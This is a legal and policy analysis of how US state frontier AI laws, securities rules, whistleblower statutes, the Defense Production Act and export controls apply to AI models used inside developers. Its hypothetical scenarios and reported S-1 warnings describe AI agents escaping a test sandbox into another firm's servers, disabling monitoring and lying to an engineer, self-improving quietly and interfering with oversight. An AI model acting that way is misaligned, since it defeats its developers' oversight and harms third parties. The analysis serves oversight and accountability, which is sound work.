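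The shared wording favours the first view for models on the market, but not necessarily for internal models. The RAISE Act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A model that runs only on its developer's computers in California may not meet any of these conditions. In scenario 1 the agents entered servers in New York, but that is weak grounds for saying the model was operating there.

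### Duties inside the company

A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document about how it manages catastrophic risk. That term has a narrow meaning. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

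- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The risk may come from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment", so the model does not have to be on the market.

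SB 53 requires the framework to cover ten topics, several of which concern work inside the company. The developer must describe how it reviews its safeguards when deciding to release a model "or use it extensively internally", and how it assesses and manages "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use of its frontier models", including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also explain how it protects unreleased weights from theft, which is relevant to scenario 5.

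Other duties begin only at release. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a developer doesn't have to publish a report for a model it keeps inside the company.

For internal models, the developer instead reports confidentially to the Office of Emergency Services, California's disaster agency. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it has told the office about, it must send a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use". The word "any" is a weakness because it requires the developer to summarize the assessments it has made but sets no minimum number. The developer could not stop assessing altogether, since it has to follow its own framework, which must explain how it assesses internal risk. But it largely decides how often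 and how thoroughly to assess that risk.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. In version B of scenario 4, the company would find it very hard to claim that exception because its chief executive had received the written report. Its better defence is that the danger was not "catastrophic" in the statutory sense. An attack on a water utility could easily injure more than 50 people, but if a human hacker directed the model throughout, the attack might have meaningful human oversight and so fall outside the definition. SB 53 therefore arguably forbids the statement, though it does not forbid the silence in version A. The testers' findings may still belong in the next quarterly summary.

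Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. The $1 million cap is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that could owe it. The law gives no one the power to halt research or withdraw a model from internal use. The attorney general might still get a court order by arguing that a breach of SB 53 is an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. SB 53 leaves remedies under other laws intact, which helps that argument, but no court appears to have ruled on it. Victims receive no compensation under SB 53, and the Illinois law expressly creates no private right to sue.

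### Which events count as incidents

California gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it. New York and Illinois give 72 hours, starting when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three states require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

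The three laws define an incident in nearly identical words, with four categories. The table applies them to the first three scenarios.

| Category of incident | 1. Break-out | 2. Disabled monitoring | 3. Quiet self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury | No, nobody touched the weights | No | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Doubtful, because the loss was $400,000 | No, there was no known harm | No |
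| Loss of control that causes death or injury | No, nobody was hurt | No | No |
| Deception of the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, showing materially increased catastrophic risk | Only if the agents deceived the company | Possible | No |

Scenario 1 seems like the kind of event a frontier AI law should cover, because agents escaped their developer's control and broke into a New York firm. But loss of control counts only if it causes "death or bodily injury", and the firm lost data and money. A lawyer could argue that this loss was harm from a catastrophic risk, since the definition of that term includes both evading control and carrying out a cyberattack. However, the definition also requires more than $1 billion of damage, which is 2,500 times what the firm spent.

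The deception category has an exception for "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The exception probably would not protect the company, which designed its test to measure hacking, not whether agents would deceive their developer. But finding a hole in a network does not necessarily deceive anyone. The argument for a duty to report would be much stronger if the agents had disguised their traffic to get past the company's monitoring. On the present facts, there is only a weak argument that scenario 1 must be reported. The same words would have been a problem in July 2026, because the known harm to Hugging Face was also to computers and data.

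Scenario 2 fits better. The agent removed the monitoring during ordinary work, so the exception for evaluations does not apply. It then told an engineer that the monitoring was still running. The company could argue that the agent removed the software openly and lied only afterwards, so it did not use deception to subvert anything, but the lie could have helped keep the monitoring off for longer. The requirement that the agent act "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" is harder to meet. Nine unmonitored hours might meet it if the agent had access to weights or security credentials, but may not if it was doing routine programming. Whether the company must report the incident is therefore arguable, and the company makes the first judgement itself.

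In scenario 3, the company would have no incident to report, because a rapid rise in capability fits none of the incident categories. The state would have to learn of the research from a quarterly summary. If the three months of research began the day after the company sent one, the next might not arrive until the research was ending.

The theft in scenario 5 is not an incident either, unless somebody is hurt. SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers defines the same term more broadly, to include a theft of weights that leads to property damage. So the legislature had wider wording available but did not use it for the reporting duty.

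Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders cannot use it to find out whether OpenAI reported the October incidents in which its agents disabled monitoring. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report with anonymised totals.

### Adequate safety or a published plan

Americans for Responsible Innovation says no existing law requires adequate safety practices, and the text of SB 53 largely supports this claim. Under the law, a developer's framework "describes how" the developer "approaches" each topic. The developer chooses its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and its own safeguards, and the state can penalise it for failing to comply with "its own frontier AI framework". The legislature wrote that it intended "to create more transparency", and that safety would depend partly on developers taking due care.

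On this reading, a company could comply fully by publishing a modest plan and following it, because the law would hold it to rules it wrote itself. It could also weaken the plan later, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

SB 53 can also be read more strictly. It defines a framework as protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so a document that mitigated nothing would arguably not be a framework. The company would then have violated the law by failing to publish a "compliant document". The framework must also address the "adequacy" of the company's safeguards, and courts must interpret SB 53 liberally in light of its purposes. New York's version is a little more demanding, because developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic. The ban on misleading statements also discourages companies from presenting a weak plan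 as a strong one.

The stricter reading probably rules out an empty framework but not a weak one. None of the three laws sets an acceptable level of risk or requires every developer to use a particular technical safeguard, so a judge would have no statutory level of safety to enforce. SB 53 clearly requires covered developers to have a framework and follow it, but it is arguable whether the framework must meet a minimum standard of quality.

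Requiring a developer to follow its own framework can still matter a good deal. If the developer in scenario 1 had promised in its framework to run hacking tests without internet access, the open connection would itself be a violation, even if no agent had used it. The state would not have to prove intent, carelessness or harm. It would have a much weaker case if the framework had promised only "appropriate isolation".

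### Auditors in Illinois and California

From January 1, 2028, the Illinois law requires a large developer to hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies.

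The auditor must state whether the company has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess its internal controls. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The required audit covers the framework, the internal-use summaries and the ban on misleading statements, but not incident reporting, which is in a different section of the Act.

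*Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) describes the audits as a way to confirm that companies comply with "their own standards". That supports the published-plan reading, because an auditor may have no deviation to report if a company has followed a weak framework. Audits are still useful, since a company cannot easily claim to monitor its agents if an outsider with access to its records finds that it often does not.

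Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws on AI auditors on September 9, 2026. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* presents one of them, his SB 813, as the first framework of its kind in the nation for independent assessments of AI. The bill's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to develop criteria for approving "independent verification organizations", which must have technical expertise and be independent of the companies they assess. SB 813 expressly does not require developers to use one.

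SB 813 may give developers a reason to volunteer for audits. It treats an audit that followed a recognised standard as relevant but not conclusive evidence if someone sues over harm from an AI system. A company that expects to be accused of negligence might therefore pay for an audit to help its defence.

The companion law regulates AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public registry of them by January 1, 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may conduct the audits the law covers. An auditor may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. Neither law changes the answer for any of the five scenarios in December 2026.

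### Three gaps in the rules for internal use

Kwon and Casper found their three gaps by comparing four sets of rules: SB 53, the RAISE Act, a federal bill introduced in 2025, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 with its 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models. They examined whether each set covered internal systems, how it dealt with systems that keep changing, and what regulators could find out under it. Their evidence comes from the wording of the rules, not their enforcement. When they wrote in January 2026, SB 53 had been in force for less than a month.

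The first gap, which Kwon and Casper point out, is that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act defines "extensively", so it could refer to how long staff use a model, how much they use it or how heavily they rely on its work. They overstate the problem by describing extensive use as the threshold that triggers obligations. The word appears only in the topic about reviewing safeguards before a decision. Neither the quarterly summaries nor the duty to manage risk from internal use has such a threshold. But a company could still skip the review by calling a large programme of agents a trial.

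The amended New York law and the Illinois law, which came later, also use "extensively" without defining it. New York's Department of Financial Services could define it, because the amendments give it broad power to make rules. California's Department of Technology must recommend updated definitions each year, but only of the terms for frontier models and their developers.

Another gap is that companies check compliance at particular moments while internal systems change continuously. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a system in January, then trains it further every day in February and connects it to new tools. By March the system may be far more capable, even though no single change was large enough to require a new disclosure under the company's own criteria. New York's law is modestly better because its office must agree to any reporting schedule other than a quarterly one,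 whereas developers in California can choose their own. Illinois's yearly audits are too infrequent to track such a system, though an auditor could check whether the company had applied its criteria honestly.

Authorities still know much less than companies do. California receives summaries of risk assessments without the test data behind them, and Kwon and Casper found no independent way for officials to verify what a company writes. Officials in New York and Illinois will learn from registration which developers exist. But developers list only names, addresses, owners and contacts on the Illinois form, so officials will not learn from it which models a company is running internally.

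The Illinois audits are the most substantial answer to any of the three gaps, because from 2028 an outside auditor will be able to compare a company's statements with its records. The company will choose and pay the auditing firm, and the state will receive a redacted report. Officials will know less than the auditor, but they will not have to rely on the company's statements alone.

Kwon and Casper suggest that duties could instead depend on what a system does, such as whether the company relies on its work, gives it access to sensitive infrastructure or runs it with reduced safeguards. They concede that regulators would have to trust companies to report this truthfully. Alternatively, they suggest applying the rules once the total computing power a company uses to run a model passes a set threshold. A threshold would be harder to evade but might not closely reflect the danger. No state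 has adopted either approach.

### Federal efforts to override the state laws

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order cannot repeal a state law. To defeat a state law in court, the government would have to show that the law conflicts with valid federal law or with the Constitution.

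Despite the order, New York finalised its law and Illinois passed one. In July 2026, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concluded that the three states had created essentially a national framework "even without federal action". As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no statute that overrides these state laws, and there appears to be no public ruling that blocks any of them.

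The federal government or a developer could challenge a state law as unconstitutional by arguing that it lets one state regulate business across the whole country. The Supreme Court made that argument harder in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs even though farmers elsewhere raised most of the pigs.

Free speech may give developers a better argument. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. A developer could say that a compulsory framework likewise forces it to publish opinions about risk. The state would reply that safety procedures are much closer to ordinary business facts than to views about hate speech. The state could probably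 defend the confidential summaries of internal use more easily than the published framework, because the company gives the summaries only to the state.

SB 53 also allows for federal rules and contracts. The Office of Emergency Services may let developers satisfy the incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard that is at least as strict. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. If a defence agency's contract barred a company from disclosing anything about a particular model, the company could leave that model out of its summaries to California, even if it was the company's most capable model.

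## What companies must disclose, and who may speak

Most of the laws examined so far depend on someone outside the company noticing a problem first, and internal use gives outsiders little to notice. Kwon and Casper argue that internal use still matters to the public because it affects what a company later releases and how soon. Oversight therefore depends largely on whether any law requires the company to report, and whether its employees can safely do so if it doesn't.

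Reuters reported in a September 2026 explainer, carried by CNA, that a company may have no clear duty to disclose alarming behaviour it discovers in testing. A duty usually arises only if there is also a data breach, an effect on investors, harm to consumers or an industry-specific trigger. SB 53's incident reports are a partial exception, because they can cover an agent that deceives its developer.

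### Cyberattacks and leaked data

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of shares and other investments, requires listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company must decide whether an incident is material "without unreasonable delay". The notice is public and describes the incident and its likely effect on the business. The US Attorney General can postpone it if publication would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

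More frontier developers now have to follow this rule. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, went public in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19. OpenAI is still private; it filed confidentially for a listing in June, but its chief executive has signalled that it will not go ahead, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

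The SEC's definition of an incident covers only unauthorised events that endanger the company's own systems or the information on them. If a listed developer's agents broke into another firm's servers, as in scenario 1, the developer might not have to report the break-in under this rule.

All 50 states require companies to tell people when certain kinds of personal information leak. In California, a business must notify affected residents within 30 days of discovering the breach. If more than 500 are affected, it must also send a sample of the notice to the state's attorney general within 15 days of notifying the residents. The statute covers only listed kinds of data, such as a name together with a Social Security number, and the list does not include model weights or test results. The business that owns the data must notify individuals, so in scenario 1 the New York firm would have to tell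 its own users what the developer's agents had copied.

A federal law could eventually require faster reports. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 gives companies in important industries 72 hours to report a serious incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), but this duty does not apply until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in 2024, missed its October 2025 deadline to finalize it and moved its target to May 2026. Reuters did not include the rule in its September overview of disclosure duties. The grades here are based on the assumption that the rule is not yet in force.

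CISA's proposal covered most companies above a certain size in 16 sectors, including information technology. It did not single out AI developers, but a large one would probably have to report attacks on its own systems. The rule would not require it to report a dangerous test result.

### The duty not to mislead investors

Federal securities law forbids false statements and misleading half-truths in connection with the sale of shares. This also applies to private companies when they raise money from investors. But in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the SEC's main anti-fraud rule. An omission violates that rule only if it makes something the company has said misleading.

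A company that sells shares to the public for the first time must disclose much more. It must file a registration statement, known as an S-1, that describes the main risks to the business. If the statement omits a required material fact, people who bought the shares can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. Lawyers therefore have a strong reason to include every risk they can think of.

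Companies also have a reason to disclose what has already gone wrong. In 2018 Google discovered that a flaw had exposed private data from its social network, Google+. Its parent company, Alphabet, then told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit let shareholders sue, because a warning that something might happen can be misleading once it has happened.

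### Anthropic's filing

Anthropic published its S-1 on October 26, 2026. Risk factors take up 93 of its 335 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, SpaceX's risk factors take up about 38 of 277 pages, although much of its business is rockets and satellites.

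Several of the warnings concern internal deployment. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that its models "write a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly perform its research, including safety research. Anthropic warns that misaligned behaviour in internal use could result in "models operating outside of our intended controls". On self-improvement, CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports Anthropic's warnings that models could pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate" and that AI-assisted research could move "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concludes that self-improvement is the company's core business plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it.

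Other passages closely match the scenarios. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring does not cover every internal deployment. Anthropic also reports incidents in which models, including its own, tried to interfere with systems for evaluating or overseeing them. In one of the break-ins during its hacking tests, an early model gained administrator access, changed system settings and reached an individual's personal information. On concealed capability, The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that Anthropic warns some abilities may go undiscovered until after release. On theft, Anthropic mentions foreign states and insiders, including people who might take a job at the company under a false identity.

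This is a good deal to disclose about work that no customer sees, and Anthropic can be liable to shareholders if the information is wrong. But an S-1 is meant to let investors judge the business. They learn from it that monitoring has gaps, and an official would need to know more than that to get the gaps closed. A draft that Reuters saw in September gave no figure for spending on safety, though Anthropic had said elsewhere that safety work used about 6% of its AI research computing power during one week in July. Many of the warnings describe only what "could" happen, and thezvi thinks the company downplayed the danger.

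Investors paid $83 a share for Anthropic despite the risks it disclosed. The price was above the announced range of $70 to $78, and the sale raised $81.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, objects that Anthropic could admit it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify" and still go public. The SEC could not stop the offering on that ground. It can delay an offering if the disclosures are inadequate, but it does not judge whether the business is safe.

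Anthropic made the filing because it wanted to sell shares to the public. It must now update investors in regular reports, while OpenAI can avoid both the filing and the reports by staying private.

### Which duties apply, and when

The next table covers scenarios 2, 4 and 5. The imaginary company is not publicly traded, so the SEC rows show what would change if it were.

| Scenario | Duty | Grade | When | Who learns |
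|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Disabled monitoring | Incident report under SB 53 | Arguable | Within 15 days of discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| 2, if customers' data leaks | Breach notice | Clear, for the kinds of data the statute lists | Within 30 days of discovery | The customers, and the attorney general if more than 500 Californians are affected |
| 4. Concealed capability | Summary of internal risk under SB 53 | Arguable | Up to about three months later | Office of Emergency Services |
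| 4, if the company is listed | Updated risk factors | Arguable | In its next regular report | Investors and the public |
| 5. Stolen model | None | None | Never | Nobody |
| 5, if the company is listed | SEC notice | Clear, if the theft is material | Four business days after the company decides that it is | Investors and the public |

In scenario 2, a listed company would arguably have suffered a cybersecurity incident, since an agent altered its systems without permission. But nine hours without monitoring, with no sign of harm, would probably not be material, so the company would not have to tell investors.

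A dangerous capability is not a cybersecurity incident, so the four-day rule does not apply to scenario 4 in either version. In version A, a listed company that had warned only that its models "could" develop such abilities would be in a similar position to Alphabet. In version B, the false statement could be securities fraud if investors relied on it, even if the company was private but raising money.

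The oddest result comes from Scenario 5, where the imaginary company does not have to tell anyone that its best model's weights were stolen, because no personal data leaked and nobody has been hurt. If it were listed, it could hardly argue that the theft was immaterial. If it noticed the theft on a Monday and decided the same day that it was material, it would have to publish a notice by Friday, 14 days after the theft. If CISA's rule were in force, the company would probably have to tell CISA by Thursday. For now, whether anyone outside the company learns that an unknown party has a dangerous model depends on whether the company is listed.

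### Protection for employees

If the company in scenario 4 conceals what its model can do, outsiders will probably find out only from an employee. American law lets employers dismiss most workers for almost any reason, so an employee who wants to report a danger needs a statute that forbids retaliation. Four such statutes are particularly relevant to a developer in California, and all require the employee to have a reasonable belief, not proof.

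| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | The attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a similar colleague who can investigate |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Any employee | A violation of law | A government agency, a superior, or a colleague who can investigate |
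| Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 | Employees of listed companies and of their contractors | Fraud, or a violation of SEC rules | A federal agency, Congress or a superior |
| Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 | Anyone who reports to the SEC | A violation of securities law | The SEC |

Under the Dodd-Frank Act, a person whose report leads to penalties of more than $1 million can also receive 10% to 30% of what the government collects.

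SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must give an employee who makes a report monthly updates, and it must share reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. A tester in scenario 4 could use this channel to get the finding to the board even though the chief executive had not disclosed it.

None of these statutes clearly protects an employee who goes to a journalist. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), two auditors lost their jobs after telling a newspaper about weak financial controls, and the Ninth Circuit held that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act did not protect them. This may be one reason people who want to warn the public tend to resign first. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026. In a statement that thezvi reproduces in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he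 described himself as "joining a parade of former colleagues". He also argued that specific rules and new laws would not be enough without a change in the companies' culture.

### Research that is dangerous but lawful

An employee has the least protection when she thinks the research is dangerous but it breaks no law. Of the four statutes, only SB 53 protects a report about danger alone, and it leaves out most of the people likely to see the danger. A safety tester qualifies, but an engineer who builds training software probably does not, even if she understands the risk better, and neither does an outside contractor.

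The danger must also be "specific and substantial" and meet SB 53's narrow definition of catastrophic risk. The tester in scenario 4 has a good argument, because the test results describe a particular kind of attack. Her protection is still only arguable, since the attack might involve enough human oversight to fall outside that definition. An employee whose only concern is that research is moving too fast would have a weaker case. In version B, the tester would have a stronger one, because she could reasonably believe that the company's statement violated SB 53's ban on misleading claims.

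The engineer's best option may be to check whether the company is following its own safety framework. If she reasonably believes it is not, she can report a violation of SB 53, and section 1102.5 protects her whatever her job is. If the company has made a statement that misleads investors, she can report it to the SEC. If the company is following its framework and has told investors the truth, she can still write to the attorney general, but the company could probably fire her for it.

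Employees in New York may be better protected, although Kwon and Casper found no whistleblower protections in the RAISE Act. New York's general labour law protects any worker, including former employees and independent contractors, who reports a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if the activity is legal. Workers must usually make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to an agency. Illinois has protected similar reports since 2025.

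### Non-disclosure agreements

AI companies require staff to keep their research secret. Until May 2024, OpenAI also threatened former employees in its exit documents with the loss of shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. It dropped the practice after journalists revealed it.

SB 53 forbids contracts that prevent covered employees from making the reports it protects. An SEC rule likewise forbids anyone to use confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to the agency. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 because its agreements made departing staff give up whistleblower awards.

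The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 allows a person to disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer who gave an agency details of dangerous but lawful research could still face a trade secret claim.

### The federal whistleblower bill

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with bipartisan support, would fill much of this gap. It would protect employees and independent contractors who report a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" from AI to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company had broken no law. It would also protect those who report weak security that could let someone steal the technology, such as the flaw a review identified in one variation of scenario 5. The bill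 does not appear to have become law as of early December 2026. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and supporters would have to reintroduce it.

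## Federal powers over companies, exports and emergencies

An employee's warning is useful only if the official who receives it can act on it. The federal government has several broad powers over companies that it can use even if no one has been injured and no customer deceived. Congress created most of them for wars, shortages and embargoes. They matter to the internal use of AI only if they let officials learn about it, set conditions on it or stop it.

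### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 so that the president could direct private industry for national defence. Section 705 lets the president obtain information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" when necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. It also lets officials inspect premises and take sworn testimony. Section 705 applies even if the company has not sold or released anything, so it is better suited to internal models than most federal powers are.

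President Biden relied on the Act in Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023. The order directed the Department of Commerce to make developers of the most capable models report on their training runs, who held the model weights, how those weights were protected, and the results of safety tests. LawAI reports that Commerce was demanding this information by late January 2024. That September, the department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but never finalized it. President Trump rescinded Biden's order within hours of returning to office in January 2025 (Loesel 2026, *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*).

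The rescission ended the reports but left section 705 intact, so a president could order them again. It is arguable whether a court would uphold the order. Some critics said the Act concerns production, not restriction, which LawAI considers a legally dubious objection. A better objection is that Commerce has mostly used section 705 for single surveys of defence industries, not for indefinite reporting. Its last survey of the AI sector was in 1994. Newsroom America lists a recent example of a single survey, sent in November 2026 to about 500 manufacturers, on obstacles to 3D printing. A single survey of the half-dozen frontier developers would be much closer to that practice. It would also avoid the circular problem that Kwon and Casper describe, because officials could ask every developer without first suspecting one.

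The Act is temporary. It lapsed in October 2025, which stopped agencies from issuing new priority contracts, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*. Congress revived it the next month, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) reports, and has since extended it for short periods. The latest extension is in a stopgap law that funds the government until December 11, 2026. The Senate's text of that law, in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moves the Act's expiry to the same day, and GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the president signed the law in early September. The Act is therefore still in force in early December but is due to expire within days. Section 705 is not among the permanent provisions, although its wording extends the power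 to obtain information for two years after the Act ends.

Title I of the Act gives the president stronger powers, to require a company to perform government contracts before private ones and to allocate materials, services and facilities. LawAI suggests that the government could in theory allocate scarce AI chips only to developers that meet safety conditions, or order other developers to put different work first. An agency could also place a priority order so large that a developer had to take computers away from its research to fill it, delaying the research without forbidding it.

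These uses would be unprecedented, and the case for halting AI research this way is arguable at best. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the president must find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defence needs without causing appreciable hardship in the civilian market. A president could plausibly make this finding about chips, but it has to be based on scarcity, and a belief that somebody's research is dangerous would not satisfy it. During the COVID-19 pandemic the government used its priority power to get more masks and ventilators, not to stop companies from making something.

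The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has a milder but possibly more useful power under Section 6(b) of its founding statute. It can order companies to answer questions about their business for an industry study, even if nobody has accused them of wrongdoing. The power does not expire. In January 2024 the FTC used it to examine the investments and partnerships of five companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Section 6(b) clearly covers a company's use of its own models, but companies don't have to report anything under it until the FTC asks.

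### Export controls and foreign employees

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules, called the Export Administration Regulations.

If a company in San Francisco releases controlled technology to an engineer who is a citizen of India, the regulations treat the release as an export to India, even if the technology stays in the United States. This is called a deemed export. The rule does not cover releases to US citizens, lawful permanent residents or certain refugees. It is one of the few federal rules that can restrict what happens inside a laboratory, and it could affect a large share of the staff at companies that recruit worldwide.

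The deemed-export rule matters only if the technology needs a licence. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule put the weights of the most advanced models on the control list. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that in May 2025 Commerce announced it would rescind the diffusion rule, saying the rule would have "stifled American innovation". The department has not enforced it since. Former White House official Chris McGuire says in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that even under Biden, officials generally exempted new controls on emerging technology from the deemed-export rule because they worried about the effect on American business.

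BIS can also require a single company to get a licence for a particular export by sending it an "is informed" letter. The letter takes effect immediately, without publication or public comment. In August 2022 BIS used one to restrict Nvidia's sales of AI chips to China and Russia.

### The order of June 12, 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, alongside Mythos 5, a counterpart available only to selected users. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around Fable's safeguards against hacking, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the administration about it.

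At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence before any foreign person anywhere could access either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* says Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. The company could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone that evening.

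The two sides disagree about whether this was necessary. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the flaw made a cyberweapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or take the model down. Anthropic replied that the tester had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders supported Anthropic on that point in an open letter. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot settle the question.

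On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which let a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and "Anthropic's foreign national employees" use Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It did not lift the restrictions on Fable. Lutnick then lifted the controls on both models, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports. Anthropic restored Fable worldwide on July 1, 19 days after withdrawing it.

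In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations. Those terms came out of a private negotiation. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* points out that nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules.

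OpenAI avoided an order by limiting its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners on June 26, as the government had asked. No statute required the company to wait, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI objected to making such vetting the normal arrangement, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the administration cleared a broad launch on July 8.

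### Is access to a model an export?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Commerce cited two provisions. One, in the 2018 Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other, in the regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

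The main difficulty is that Anthropic's customers never received the model. They sent questions to its servers and got answers back. BIS had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands, and those opinions were still on the BIS website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, a step that would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

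Commerce could reply that access to a model may eventually give away much of its technology, because a rival can ask the model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein offers a narrower theory, that a model's answer could itself be controlled technology if it contains information needed to build a controlled hacking tool. That might justify restricting certain answers, but the letter restricted the whole model.

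The order was also very broad. The military intelligence provision concerns particular countries, but the letter covered every foreign person, including Canadians. The 2018 Act describes a process in which several agencies identify emerging technologies together, but the head of BIS told Congress that no such review had taken place and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

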